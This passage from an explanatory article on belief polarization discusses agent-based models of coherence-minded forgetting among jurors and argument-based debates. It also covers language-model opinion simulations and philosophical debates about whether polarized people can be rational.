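| At the start | +3, +1, −2 | +2 | −3, −1, +2 | −2 |
| After the witness for guilt | +3, +1, +1.5 | +5.5 | −3, −1, +2 | −2 |
| After the witness for innocence | +3, +1, +1.5 | +5.5 | −3, −1, −1.5 | −5.5 |

After the first witness, Mona's four reasons add up to +3.5, which favours guilt, so she forgets her only reason for innocence and her balance rises to +5.5. Nick's four reasons add up to −0.5, which still favours innocence. He has two reasons for guilt, +2 and +1.5, and he forgets the weaker one, which he has just heard. After the second witness, Mona forgets the new reason, while Nick keeps it and forgets his +2.

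With unlimited memory, Mona would have stayed at +2 and Nick at −2, because the two new reasons cancel out. Instead, the gap between them grew from 4 to 11. This is belief polarization in the strict sense, and it happened even though they agreed on the strength of every reason. Sharing the reasons they started with as well would have brought both to zero, leaving them undecided, but only if they could remember every reason.

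Weight-minded forgetting would have brought the two jurors closer. Both would have dropped their reason of strength 1 after the first witness. The second witness's reason would then have tied with the first's as the weakest, so each juror would have dropped one of the two. They would have ended on the same side whether both kept the first witness's reason (+2.5 and +0.5) or both kept the second's (−0.5 and −2.5).

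Under coherence-minded forgetting, a person changes sides only if the new reasons they hear at one time outweigh their whole balance. At the start, Mona could have changed Nick's mind by telling him her reason of 3, which would have brought his total to +1. Once his balance has reached −5.5, the same reason makes no difference. Reasons too weak to change his mind individually don't add up if he hears them one at a time, because he forgets each one before the next arrives. Even at the start, two new reasons of 1.5 for guilt would have changed his mind only if he had heard them together.

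### What happens in the full group

The table shows the average number of steps before all 50 people held the same set of reasons. The last row instead gives the number of groups that reached this point, because so few did.

| What people forget | Discussion alone | With outside information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61,291 steps | 372 steps |
| A random reason | 3,633 steps | Never |
| The weakest reason | 794 steps | 140 steps |
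| The weakest reason against the view they currently support | 36 of 1,000 runs converged | None of 1,000 runs converged |

People with unlimited memories always agree eventually, but through discussion alone this takes them more than 61,291 steps on average. (The exact average is unknown because Singer and colleagues stopped the runs at 100,000 steps, when 32 of the 1,000 had not finished.) If each person starts with seven random reasons, the group has about 250 different ones, many of them known to only one person. Late in the discussion, that person has a 1 in 50 chance of speaking next, and then about a 1 in 250 chance of choosing the reason that nobody else knows, so the group would wait about 12,500 steps on average to hear it. With outside information, people don't have to wait because they can collect the missing reasons themselves.

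Forgetting at random speeds up agreement in a less attractive way, by removing reasons from the group. Everyone hears a reason when somebody states it, so stated reasons spread, while others disappear as the people who knew them forget them. If outside information keeps replacing what people forget, the group never settles, and people's balances move up and down without separating into camps. Weight-minded people agree sooner because they all keep the strongest reasons they hear, until everyone has the same seven.

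Coherence-minded groups, by contrast, usually divide into believers and disbelievers, and each camp becomes more confident. The members of each camp come to hold the same reasons, and then nothing changes. In a separate set of 1,000 runs with discussion alone, only 45 groups reached a shared view. When groups also received outside information, fewer than 0.01 per cent of a million did so, always within the first nine steps.

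The next table describes the camps. The figures on their sizes for discussion alone cover only the groups that split.

| | Discussion alone | With outside information |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least 20% of people in the smaller camp | 71% | 92% |
| Runs with at least 40% of people in the smaller camp | 30% | 45% |
| Gap between the camps' average balances after 200 steps | About 35 | About 60 |
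| Spread of balances within a camp after 200 steps | About 1.0 | About 0.5 |

The near-even splits are less surprising than they look, because each person's first reasons are equally likely to favour either side, so about half the group leans each way before anyone speaks. By chance alone, the smaller side would start with at least 40 per cent of the people in about 88 per cent of groups. Far fewer groups are so evenly divided at the end, so discussion must change many people's minds before the two sides become fixed. In the model, the original disagreement comes from differences in what people happened to know. The model's main contribution is to explain why discussion, which might be expected to end such a disagreement, can deepen it.

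Outside information widens the split because it supplies each camp with stronger reasons. About 250 of the 500 reasons favour each side, and the seven strongest on each side have a total strength of about 31.5 on average. If each camp held its seven strongest reasons, the two would be about 63 apart, close to the gap of 60 in the simulations. People in the simulations therefore end up remembering almost the strongest possible case for their own side and none of the reasons against it.

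However, people who receive outside information do not all get the same evidence, so the wider gap is not purely belief polarization. Discussion alone is the stricter test because everyone hears the same new reasons.

### How much does the result depend on the details?

Singer and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the number of people from 3 to 200, the number of reasons from 100 to 1,000, and the size of memory from 3 to 25, and when people in the same group had memories of different sizes. Being able to remember more than seven out of 500 reasons makes a split less likely. But even when people could remember half of 100 reasons, 68.2 per cent of groups split through discussion alone, and 81.5 per cent split with outside information. Singer and colleagues think a group could occasionally split even if its members could remember all the reasons but one.

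Polarization does not depend on the exact rule of forgetting either. Groups also polarize if people forget the strongest opposing reason first, and they often polarize under milder rules that balance coherence against strength.

A more serious limitation is that nobody in the model can challenge a reason. If Mona learned that the witness behind Nick's strongest reason had been lying, she could not tell him so. She could only offer a reason for guilt, which Nick might forget immediately. In a real jury room, showing Nick that the witness lied would remove one of the reasons keeping him on his side, and he might then take her other arguments more seriously. The model may make camps look more permanent than they would be among people who can criticize each other's evidence.

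### Does forgetting make groups less accurate?

People in the original model cannot combine what they know either. For example, one juror may know that the accused left home in a blue shirt, and another that the killer wore red. Neither fact means much alone, but together they suggest that the accused is innocent. Singer, Bramson and colleagues (2019) allowed for such cases in *Don't forget forgetting* by having people exchange facts that may support a conclusion only in combination. They also measured accuracy, counting a person as right if they held the view that all 100 facts in the model supported together.

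They varied both what people chose to say and what people forgot. In groups of 25 with unlimited memories, 88 per cent of people were right after 1,000 steps if speakers chose the most informative fact they could add, 77 per cent if they spoke at random, and 63 per cent if they chose whatever best supported their own view. When people could remember only ten facts, how they chose what to say changed the result by only about five or six percentage points.

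Coherence-minded forgetting, the rule that splits groups, was more accurate than forgetting at random but less accurate than weight-minded forgetting, which keeps the most informative facts. Across all the group and memory sizes tested, the differences were 11 and 4.4 percentage points when people spoke at random. When everyone argued for their own side, both shrank to less than two points.

After 1,000 steps, the way people forgot facts explained 79 times as much of the variation in accuracy as the way they shared them, though both explained only a tiny part of the total variation. After ten steps, sharing explained about 3.3 times as much as forgetting. Singer and colleagues suggest that forgetting matters more in the long run because it can be permanent. A juror who keeps quiet about a fact can still mention it later, but discussion cannot bring back a fact once everyone who knew it has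 forgotten it.

Some of the same researchers later asked whether a second round of discussion could help a group that had become stuck. *The epistemic advantages of representative deliberation* (Berger, Singer and colleagues, 2026) returns to the simpler model, with 500 reasons and a memory of seven, and compares an assembly of 169 people with 13 separate groups of 13. Halfway through, one representative replaces each small group, starting with some of the strongest reasons its members hold. The 13 representatives then continue the discussion.

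In both the large assembly and the small groups, coherence-minded people usually settled within ten steps, and nobody changed their mind after the ninetieth. The representatives then exchanged reasons in a second round of discussion. When the strengths of reasons followed the same distribution as in the original model, they did about 3 per cent better than the large assembly after 1,000 steps. Representatives who collected reasons that fitted their own view did about as well, so the benefit came from the second round and not from how they collected their reasons.

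The gain is modest. The representatives are new people in the simulation, and the small-group members they represent keep the beliefs they had. A divided town might reach a better decision this way, but it would stay divided unless its residents accepted the representatives' judgment.

### Can people polarize if they remember everything?

Kopecky (2023), in *Argumentation-induced rational issue polarisation*, doubts that people who can remember only seven reasons can have a proper debate. He objects that this limit, like the limit on Iris and Jack's checks, comes from research on short-term memory, whereas doctors and academics also rely on knowledge they have remembered for decades. People can also take notes, as jurors often do.

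The simulations in which people remember 50 of 100 reasons partly address the worry about the number seven, but not the point about notes. If Mona and Nick wrote every reason and its strength on a whiteboard and consulted the whole list before deciding, they would be like people with unlimited memories, who always agree in the end.

Kopecky therefore built a model in which 12 people with perfect memories exchange arguments. *Capturing Argument in Agent-Based Models* (Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between single reasons, arguments that connect premises to a conclusion, and the use people make of both in debate. Mona and Nick exchange only single reasons, whereas the people in Kopecky's model construct arguments with two or three premises and choose them for a purpose.

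The group's members begin with opinions on 15 statements, and five more statements come up during the debate. They may accept a statement, reject it or suspend judgment. Anyone who accepts all the premises of an argument must also accept its conclusion. If a new argument shows that a person's opinions are inconsistent, they make the smallest change that restores consistency. If several changes are equally small, they pick one at random.

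One argument can divide people who used to agree. Suppose Olga and Pete both think that a bridge has cracks, that any bridge with cracks should close, and that this bridge should stay open. A neighbour points out that the first two opinions imply that the bridge should close. Olga decides that it should close, while Pete still thinks it should stay open and decides that it has no cracks. Neither has forgotten anything or ignored the argument, and each has changed only one opinion, but they now disagree about both the cracks and the closure.

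Kopecky simulated 1,000 debates for each of several styles of arguing. He sorted people into groups with similar opinions, and counted a debate as polarizing if opinions became more alike within the groups and further apart between them. When people started with random opinions, all the styles led to some polarization. It was strongest when people argued from premises they accepted themselves, whether to support their own position or to attack somebody else's. It was much weaker when they argued from premises the other person accepted.

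The difference was clearer when the debates began with three opposed groups. The groups moved much closer together when people argued from the other person's premises, even if they were trying to show that the person's views were inconsistent. When people argued only to support their own positions, the groups stayed far apart for a long time. Arguing this way could even divide people who had started out agreeing on 80 per cent of the statements.

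Kopecky's dissertation, *Polarisation, Diversity, and Dialectical Structures*, reports that groups polarize when people argue only from their own beliefs and depolarize when they argue from other people's. That is too simple for groups that begin with random opinions, since even arguments from shared premises pushed members of these groups slightly apart.

Polarization in this model is also temporary. Each new argument rules out some combinations of opinions, and if the debate goes on long enough, only one combination remains and everyone has to adopt it. Kopecky usually stopped the debates before then, after an average of 70 to 110 arguments, because he doubted that real debates get that far. In the debates he continued, people who argued only for their own position often stayed divided almost until the end, while those who tried to convert others came together gradually. So people with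 perfect memory can still polarize in this model, but they can't stay polarized forever, as people can when they forget in a coherence-minded way.

In *Rational Polarization*, Assaad and Hahn present a Bayesian model in which a group can also polarize even if no one forgets anything, as long as people share only their best evidence. Like Kopecky, they question how much we can conclude about rationality from models of people with very limited abilities.

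### What happens when people invent new arguments?

In Singer and colleagues' model, people can repeat reasons but cannot make up new ones. *Natural-Language Multi-Agent Simulations of Argumentative Opinion Dynamics* (Betz 2022) tested whether this matters by replacing numerical reasons with written posts about legalizing drugs. Each simulation had 20 agents, and each agent kept eight posts in view. All of them ran on GPT-2, a 2019 language model that predicts the next word in a text. To find an agent's opinion, Betz gave the model the agent's eight posts and compared the probabilities it then assigned to statements for and against legalization.

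In Betz's simulations, some agents only passed on posts from a collection of 660 taken from a debating website. At each step, other agents had a one-in-five chance of writing a new post. Betz combined these types with four ways of choosing posts from other agents, and ran 150 simulations of each combination. One of these ways, which he calls confirmation bias, is his version of coherence-minded forgetting. An agent looks at a small sample of posts and, if any fail to support its current opinion, looks at a second sample and takes the most supportive posts from both.

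Betz concludes that agents who only passed on posts behaved broadly as Singer and colleagues' model predicts. The evidence is weak. Agents with the confirmation-bias rule formed more clusters than agents who chose posts at random, but they very rarely split into two camps that included nearly everyone. They also disagreed less overall than agents using any of the other three rules. Some of these simulations had not settled when Betz stopped them after 150 steps, so clearer camps might have formed later.

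In Singer and colleagues' model, people add every reason they hear before deciding what to forget, so a strong enough argument can change their minds. Betz's agents instead look for posts that support what they already think before taking any in, which is closer to the bias that Lord, Ross and Lepper described in the students they studied.

Once agents could write, their style mattered far more than how they chose posts. In some groups, Betz set the agents to use the most predictable words, which produced conventional posts. More than 70 per cent of these groups reached full agreement, and many of the others split into two camps. When agents were set to write less predictably, fewer than 2 per cent of groups reached full agreement and at most 5 per cent split into two camps.

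Betz thinks the group becomes more uniform because agents write posts that fit the ones they have just read, and others who adopt these posts then write similar ones. Surprising posts interrupt this process. But every agent used the same language model, so the predictable writers may have agreed partly because they all had the same habits. People with different educations and interests might write less similar arguments. Betz also tested only one topic, and predictable writers may not agree on others. Even so, the results show that a model with a fixed stock of reasons may miss something important about discussion.

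More recent simulations with language models have studied memory and debate but have not tested coherence-minded forgetting. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents became less polarized when the researchers stopped reminding them of their own previous opinions. The final measure of polarization fell from 2.99 to 2.70, and the agents' beliefs changed more than twice as much from step to step. The reminded agents were holding on to an earlier conclusion, whereas Mona and Nick work out their beliefs afresh from the reasons they remember.

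Agents that write their own arguments can also persuade each other with bad ones. *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025) describes a debate in which 68 per cent of the changes of opinion in one group of agents followed a fallacious argument. According to *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), agents in that study tended to converge. Such agreement is not a sign that the agents reasoned better than Mona and Nick.

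A longer memory does not always reduce polarization, either. In the simulations in *Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse* (2026), people who remembered more of what they had said were less likely to drift to extremes, because their past statements anchored their opinions. But in the model in *Informational Memory Shapes Collective Behavior in Intelligent Swarms* (2024), groups with short memories stayed near the centre and groups with long memories polarized sharply. In Singer and colleagues' model, a larger memory helps because it leaves room for reasons on both sides, but neither of these two models has people weigh reasons for and against a claim.

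## Are the people in these models rational?

Whether the people in these models are rational depends on the model and on the standard of rationality. The table shows how the people in the main models fare by three standards: Bayes' rule, support from present reasons, and bounded rationality.

| People | Do they follow Bayes' rule? | Do their present reasons support their beliefs? | Do they do well within their limits? |
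|---|---|---|---|
| Cara and Dan (news site) | Yes | Yes | They have no limits |
| Gina and Hugo (exchanged records) | No | Only very weakly | Yes, if they must answer yes or no |
| Iris and Jack (used cars) | No | Yes, if they are not too sure | Yes, if each must work alone |
| Kim and Leo (two bakers) | No | No, because they count evidence twice | Probably not |
| Mona and Nick (jurors) | No | Yes | Disputed |

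### Optimal within a restriction

Haghtalab and colleagues offer their models as an alternative to full Bayesian rationality. They say that people who polarize in these models end up with "equally optimal" belief functions, so nobody needs correcting. They call a belief function optimal when no other function available to the person has a lower error or a lower total cost.

Having the best belief function open to them is weak grounds for calling a person rational. Someone who can believe only that vaccines are dangerous meets this standard, because they have only one belief function. To call a person rational for doing well within a limit, we need some reason to think that they could not easily have escaped it.

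Iris's limit is fairly believable, since she may be unable to remember more than seven checks. But she doesn't have to be certain. When she finds nothing wrong with a car, it is sound 77 per cent of the time (50 cars out of every 65), and she could say so without checking anything else. Gina's limit is harder to excuse. Her records support a probability of 51 per cent, and many people can understand that a treatment works about half the time.

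### The case for coherence-minded forgetting

Singer and colleagues defend the rationality of their jurors at more length. A juror's belief always matches the reasons she holds, so the dispute is about how she chooses which reasons to keep. Singer and colleagues argue that forgetting can be rational or irrational even though we don't directly control it, since we don't directly control our beliefs either. We can also influence what we remember by repeating a fact to ourselves, writing it down, or training ourselves to notice facts of a certain kind. And we would criticize a juror who chose to remember a trivial detail about the accused's childhood and forgot an eyewitness's testimony.

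That criticism seems to support weight-minded forgetting, in which people keep their strongest reasons. Singer and colleagues argue against this way of forgetting with the case of Ada, who can remember only four reasons.

| | Reasons for the claim | Reasons against | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6, 7 | 6, 8 | −1 |
| When a new reason arrives | 6, 7, 5 | 6, 8 | +4 |
| After weight-minded forgetting | 6, 7 | 6, 8 | −1 |
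| After coherence-minded forgetting | 6, 7, 5 | 8 | +10 |

For a moment Ada can see all five reasons, and together they support the claim. If she then forgets the weakest, she goes back to rejecting it. She knows in advance that she will hold the wrong belief and have less evidence than she has now. Coherence-minded forgetting avoids this because it always leaves her on the side that all her reasons together favoured.

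It does so by making her too confident. All five reasons give a balance of +4, but she ends at +10, which is further from +4 than the −1 she would have reached through weight-minded forgetting. In general, forgetting a reason changes the balance by exactly that reason's strength, so forgetting the weakest always changes it least. Ada's case therefore favours coherence-minded forgetting only if being on the right side matters more than having the right degree of confidence.

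Ada may also soon end up on the wrong side of the claim. Suppose she has forgotten in the coherence-minded way and then hears another reason of strength 5, this time against the claim. All the reasons she has ever heard now add up to 18 for and 19 against, so she ought to reject the claim. But she has forgotten the opposing reason of strength 6, so she counts 18 for and 13 against, forgets the new reason, and stays at +10. Singer and colleagues could answer that she does not know about this mistake, whereas weight-minded Ada makes hers knowingly.

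They also argue that if you have to forget something, it seems sensible to forget evidence you think is misleading. Suppose you have good grounds to believe that Bob did not commit a murder, although his fingerprints were on the weapon. You accept that fingerprints are usually a good guide to who committed a crime. You must then either conclude that these fingerprints are misleading or give up your belief in Bob's innocence.

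Philosophers have long worried about a similar problem, the dogmatism paradox of Saul Kripke and Gilbert Harman. Someone who knows a claim is true can infer that any future evidence against it will be misleading, and so may seem entitled to ignore that evidence. Singer and colleagues reject this inference. Their jurors listen to every new reason and add it to the others before judging anything misleading.

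However, evidence that looks misleading now may be needed later. If you later find out that Bob lied about where he was that night, the lie and the fingerprints together might show that he is guilty. If you have forgotten the fingerprints, you may think he lied only out of embarrassment.

Their remaining argument is that many philosophers count coherence among the marks of a justified belief. But philosophers usually mean coherence among a person's beliefs. A juror can believe, without contradiction, that the accused is guilty and that his alibi counts in his favour. Forgetting the alibi makes her evidence more one-sided, and it is not clear why that should be valuable in itself.

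### How different is it from biased assimilation?

The students in Lord, Ross and Lepper's experiment also seemed to hold on to evidence that suited them. Singer and colleagues say that a biased person judges a new reason by what they believed before hearing it, while a coherence-minded person judges it by what all their reasons support, including the new one, and never mistakes its strength.

This matters when the new reason is strong enough to change the person's mind, as Mona's strongest reason would have changed Nick's at the start. When the reason is weaker, the two kinds of people may act much the same, because both end up without it. By the end, Nick was about as hard to persuade as a biased person, though he became that way by listening.

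### Cada and the milder rules

Singer and colleagues also consider a case that counts against the rationality of coherence-minded forgetting. Cada can remember seven reasons. She has five for a claim, with strengths of 10, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and two against it, with strengths of 7 and 6, so her balance is +1. She then hears another reason for the claim, with a strength of only 0.5. To make room, coherence-minded forgetting requires her to drop the opposing reason of 6, one of her strongest, while she keeps all three reasons of 0.5. Her balance jumps to +7.5.

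Singer and colleagues reply that coherence is only one virtue among several, and they offer two milder rules. Under a threshold rule, people are coherence-minded only when their balance is at least a quarter of the combined strength of all their reasons. Otherwise, they forget their weakest reason. Under a double-weight rule, people count each reason on their own side as twice as strong as it is, then forget the weakest reason by that count. Either rule would let Cada keep her opposing reason. The table shows how many of 1,000 groups still polarized under each rule.

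| Rule | Discussion alone | With outside information |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 68.4% | 87.7% |
| Double weight | 49.3% | 84.1% |

Singer and colleagues conclude that any rule that gives some weight to coherence will sometimes polarize people, because people with different beliefs will treat the same evidence differently.

But the milder rules bring back the problem they were supposed to avoid. When Ada's new reason arrives, her balance of 4 is only an eighth of the combined strength of her reasons. Under the threshold rule, she would forget the new reason and return to the belief she has just seen to be wrong. The double-weight rule prevents this here, but it would not if the new reason had a strength of 2 instead of 5. Anyone who adopts these rules because of Cada can therefore no longer use Ada's case to defend them.

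One rule can satisfy both. Suppose people forget their weakest reason unless doing so would change their verdict, in which case they forget the weakest reason against that verdict. Cada would then lose a reason of 0.5, and Ada would keep her new belief. If Mona and Nick used this rule on the two witnesses they heard, they would end at +2.5 and −2.5. The gap between them would grow from 4 to 5, compared with growing to 11 under coherence-minded forgetting. So this rule can still polarize people, though only slightly in this example. Singer and colleagues did not simulate it, so it is unclear how often whole groups would split.

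Accuracy is another test of a forgetting rule, and perhaps the most natural one for bounded rationality. In the later simulations by Singer's team, weight-minded groups were right more often than coherence-minded ones. If memory is meant to help people reach true conclusions, weight-minded forgetting seems the better policy, despite its effect on Ada.

### Should the order of the evidence matter?

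Some models of polarization violate the principle that the order of the evidence should not affect what one concludes. An example is O'Connor and Weatherall's 2018 model of a scientific community, in which doctors are unsure whether a new treatment is better than the old one. Those who think it is better try it and report their results to everyone. Doctors trust a colleague's results less the further that colleague's beliefs are from their own, and beyond some distance they ignore the results. The community often splits into doctors who learn that the new treatment is better and doctors who no longer listen to them.

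A simplified version shows how the order in which Rosa hears reports can change her final belief. Suppose doctors fully trust anyone whose probability is within 0.5 of their own and ignore everyone else. Rosa gives the treatment a 0.6 chance of being better. Sam and Tara both give it 0.9. Sam has a bad result to report, with a likelihood ratio of one third, and Tara has a good one, with a ratio of 3. If Rosa hears Tara first, her probability rises to 0.82, and Sam's report then brings it back to 0.6. If she hears Sam first, her probability falls to 0.33. It now differs from Tara's by more than 0.5, so Rosa ignores Tara's report and stays at 0.33. If trust declined gradually, Rosa's final probabilities under the two orders would be closer, but in general they would still differ.

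Rosa goes wrong because her trust in a report depends on what she believes when it arrives, so the order of her evidence can change her conclusion. Distrust alone is not the problem. Dan distrusted the news site because of its bad record, and as a Bayesian he would have reached the same conclusion whatever order his evidence came in. As Kopecky points out, O'Connor and Weatherall do not claim that their doctors are fully rational.

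Coherence-minded forgetting has a similar fault. Suppose a coherence-minded juror who can remember only three reasons hears six, with strengths of 6, 4 and 2 for guilt and 5, 3 and 1 for innocence. Together they favour guilt by 3. If she hears the case for guilt first, she forgets each reason for innocence as it arrives and ends at +12. If she hears the case for innocence first, she ends at −9. A weight-minded juror would keep the three strongest reasons (6, 5 and 4) and end at +5 in either order. So limited memory alone does not make the order of the evidence matter.

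Singer and colleagues accept that their jurors' evidence depends on the path they have taken, and compare this with Kelly's account of the Stanford students. The juror at +12 and the juror at −9 are both rational by the standard of present reasons, because they now hold different reasons. But Kelly's students have different evidence because some of them discovered something, such as a flaw in a study, whereas each juror has lost some reasons, and which ones they lost depended on what they already believed.

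### Discounting what one remembers

Someone who knows that she forgets in this way should not take her memories at face value. Kelly illustrates why with a case in which everything you know about Leopold comes from one acquaintance, who tells you everything bad about him and withholds everything good. If you have no idea the acquaintance is doing this, Kelly thinks it is reasonable for you to have a low opinion of Leopold, but you have to revise that opinion once you find out.

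Mona's memory is selective about the accused, much as the acquaintance is selective about Leopold. If she knows how she forgets, she can infer almost nothing from remembering no reasons for innocence, because she would remember none even if she had heard many. People in the full simulations usually end up with a strong, one-sided set of reasons whichever side they join. A person who understood this should be little more confident at the end than her first few reasons justified.

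Singer and colleagues could say that their jurors don't know how they forget, but this is hard to reconcile with their argument that forgetting can be rational because we can train ourselves to do it well. Someone who has deliberately trained herself to forget opposing reasons is in a good position to know that she has done so.

### The best use of a small memory

Wilson's *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (working paper 2003, journal version 2014) avoids this problem by asking what rule a person with a limited memory should follow if they fully understand their own limits. The person wants to know which of two equally likely claims is true. They receive a long series of reports, each with the same chance of being right, and do not know when they will have to decide. They cannot remember the reports or how many there have been, only which of a small number of states of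 mind they are in, from "strongly against" to "strongly for".

When the decision is likely to be a long way off, the best rule is to start in the middle and move one step up or down after each report. At either end, the person should only occasionally step back when a report points the other way, because their information is best at the ends. But if they never left an end, being there would be much weaker evidence, because a few early reports could have trapped them. Suppose there are five states of mind and each report is right two thirds of the time. By Wilson's formula, the person will eventually be right about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent if they never left the ends.

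This rule can polarize people. Uma and Vic both follow it, but earlier reports have left Uma one step below the middle and Vic one step above. They then read the same four reports about whether the death penalty deters murder, two on each side. The table shows the probability each gives to deterrence, assuming neither takes one of the rare steps back.

| Latest report | Uma | Vic |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.20 | 0.80 |
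| Against deterrence | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| For deterrence | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| For deterrence | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Against deterrence | 0.06 | 0.94 |

Uma and Vic have each become surer of their original opinion, as the Stanford students reported doing. A full Bayesian would have ended exactly as sure as at the start. But Uma and Vic are not overconfident in the way Mona is, because each probability in the table is correct for a person who knows the rule and knows only which state of mind they are in. It already allows for all the reports such a person is likely to have ignored. Wilson also proves that someone following the best rule never has anything to gain by departing from it.

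Wilson shows that order matters even under this rule. It gives early reports more influence than a Bayesian would in a short series, and the latest reports more influence in a long one. This weakens the objection from order, at least as a test of bounded rationality, because the best policy for a limited mind may fail that test. But it does not justify coherence-minded forgetting, because people in Singer and colleagues' model can avoid depending on order by keeping their strongest reasons.

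Uma and Vic's disagreement is also temporary. Both occasionally leave the ends, so their starting points eventually stop mattering, and each then has a 94 per cent chance of being at the correct end. With more states of mind, they would behave more like Bayesians. If they kept a written tally of the reports, they would not need the rule.

Eguia and Hu (2024), in *Voter polarization and extremism*, extend the idea to voters who choose how much memory to use, where each extra state of mind takes more effort. All the voters start with the same prior and prefer a moderate policy. Most news is weak evidence that the times are normal. Shocking news, such as an outbreak of political violence, is rare but is strong evidence that an extreme policy is needed. If voters are impatient enough, they react to the shocking news and then ignore the ordinary news that follows. A majority come to support extreme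 policies, some on the left and some on the right, even when unlimited attention to the same news would have shown all of them that the moderate policy was best.

These voters are doing as well as they can, given their impatience and the effort of remembering. Their memories explain why they leave the centre, but whether they go left or right depends on which policy mistake they would dislike more. That is a difference in values, so this is not purely a case of belief polarization.

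### Looking harder at unwelcome evidence

The people Kelly describes have no particular limit on memory. They look harder for flaws in unwelcome studies, and for alternative explanations of unwelcome facts, than they do for welcome ones. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) takes Kelly to be committed to the view that this habit is itself rational. Kelly is more cautious, but compares the habit to normal science. Scientists spend a great deal of time on observations their theory cannot explain and very little looking for new explanations of those it can, and few people would call them unreasonable.

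Kelly also distinguishes two ways a prior belief can lead someone to reject an argument. Suppose Socrates argues that the soul is immortal and Cebes is convinced that it is not. Cebes might reason that the conclusion is false, so the argument must have a hidden flaw. Or his conviction might lead him to examine the argument closely and find a real equivocation. In the second case, he rejects the argument because of the equivocation, which would be just as good a reason if a believer in immortality had found it.

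This seems right about each flaw a person finds, but it does not settle how confident they should be overall. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty reads eight studies on whether it deters crime, four on each side, and about half of all such studies have a flaw that makes them worthless. She closely examines the four studies against deterrence and finds that two are worthless. She accepts the other four without checking them, so she counts four good studies for deterrence and two against. But about two of the unchecked studies are probably worthless as well, so the evidence is roughly even.

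Kelly accepts a version of this point. People who know about the tendency to examine unwelcome evidence more closely should be less confident in beliefs that may have benefited from it. Those who have never heard of it may reasonably believe what their evidence supports, as you might about Leopold. Kelly is less sure about this case than about Leopold's, because here the bias comes from the person's own behaviour.

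The excuse may cover fewer people than Kelly suggests. The supporter could correct her mistake without knowing any psychology, just by noticing from her own experience that she checked one set of studies and not the other. If what she did is part of her evidence in the broad sense, her evidence never supported as much confidence as she had.

Other philosophers think the problem is the theory of justification behind Kelly's defence. This theory, evidentialism, holds that whether a belief is justified at a given time depends only on the evidence the person has then. *Affective polarization, evidence, and evidentialism* argues that most of us feel that self-serving ways of gathering evidence undermine the beliefs they produce. An evidentialist cannot agree, and the chapter treats this as a reason to doubt that evidentialism is a complete account of justification.

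In *Resistance to Evidence*, Simion goes further and argues that we have a duty to form and update beliefs on available evidence, as long as nothing defeats it. On this view, a person who fails to take up easily available evidence is malfunctioning, even if their belief fits the evidence they have. An evidentialist can reply that people don't have evidence just because they could have found it, and that those who search badly deserve criticism for the search. The two sides could agree about everything the supporter did wrong and still disagree about whether her belief was unjustified.

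Begby (2022), in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, argues that polarization within or between groups need not involve any individual irrationality, though the echo chambers it helps to create may still be bad for the group as a whole. We could then regret what happens to Singer and colleagues' jury without blaming any juror, but this does not answer the narrower complaint that some ways of forgetting are better than others.

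### Is every consistent prior permissible?

These worries about memory or effort don't apply to Bayesian models, but those models need people to start with suitable priors. Nielsen and Stewart say that ideally rational people can polarize even when they share an endless stream of evidence, but this relies on a generous view of which priors are rational. Singer and colleagues object that only the most extreme subjective Bayesians accept every consistent prior as rational.

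One example is a person who reasons against induction. The more often they have seen the sun rise, the less they expect it to rise tomorrow. The rules of probability allow this. The same pattern would be sensible for someone drawing cards from a pack, since each red card drawn makes the next one less likely to be red. Something other than those rules must make it unreasonable for sunrises, and philosophers disagree about what.

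Suppose there is only one reasonable prior, so that each body of evidence supports exactly one degree of belief. Reasonable people can then polarize only if their total evidence differs. Cara and Dan would still count as rational, because they shared a prior and had seen the news site perform differently. So would the experts in Benoît and Dubra's model. The two people who were certain of opposite theories about the mints could not both count as rational, because at most one of them could have started with the reasonable prior.

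If several priors are reasonable, two people can polarize on the same evidence. But most philosophers who accept this would still exclude some priors, so a model-builder has to show that the priors in the model are reasonable. Jern and colleagues found in random simulations that polarization does not need unusual probabilities, but this does not establish whether reasonable people would hold the probabilities that produce it.

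Singer and colleagues add that different priors alone cannot explain why people form groups. If thousands of people share one prior and thousands of others share another, something else must explain why so many people share each one. Benoît and Dubra's model of experts partly answers this objection, because earlier evidence had already moved experts with similar information in the same direction.

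### Should other people's disagreement move one back?

So far, people have mostly judged the question for themselves. Suppose Mona now learns that Nick, who sat through the same trial and is just as careful as she is, thinks the accused is innocent. According to Seminar's *Persistent disagreement*, the philosophers Richard Feldman, Hilary Kornblith and David Christensen think that she should move towards his view. They take disagreement from someone with the same evidence and ability as a sign that her own grounds are inadequate.

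Kelly (2010) takes a middle position, in which other people's opinions count as evidence alongside the original evidence. Someone who has judged the original evidence correctly may therefore revise their opinion less than someone who has not. As more people independently reach the same conclusion, their opinions matter more and may eventually outweigh all the other evidence.

This gives Mona little reason to stand firm. She cannot check who judged the original evidence better, because she has forgotten the part that favoured Nick. His opinion is one of the few signs she has left that it existed. If both of them know how they forget, each should suspect that the trial was evenly balanced and move most of the way back to the middle. Gina has even less reason to stand firm. Her view rests on a majority of 51 to 49, and learning that Hugo has the opposite majority should cancel out hers.

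Mona would not learn much from counting how many jurors think the defendant is guilty. If 30 of the 50 do, they may all remember the same seven reasons, so their agreement is little better evidence than the opinion of one of them. She would probably have learned more from a vote taken before anyone spoke, when the jurors had formed their opinions from different reasons.

People can avoid moving back by denying that their opponents are equally reliable. Mona can reasonably ignore Nick if he slept through half the trial. But if she thinks he is unreliable only because he believes the accused is innocent, she is using her own verdict to dismiss evidence against it. To judge his reliability fairly, she would need other evidence, such as how often he has been right about questions they have both since been able to check.

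## Does it matter that people can foresee their own polarization?

Mona and Gina have reason to doubt themselves once they learn that someone equally careful disagrees with them. But people may have reason for doubt before they meet any opponent, if they can tell in advance which way their opinions will move. The philosopher Kevin Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, argues that they often can, and that standard Bayesian models of polarization cannot explain this. (Assaad and Hahn's paper has the same main title but is a different work.)

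### The martingale property

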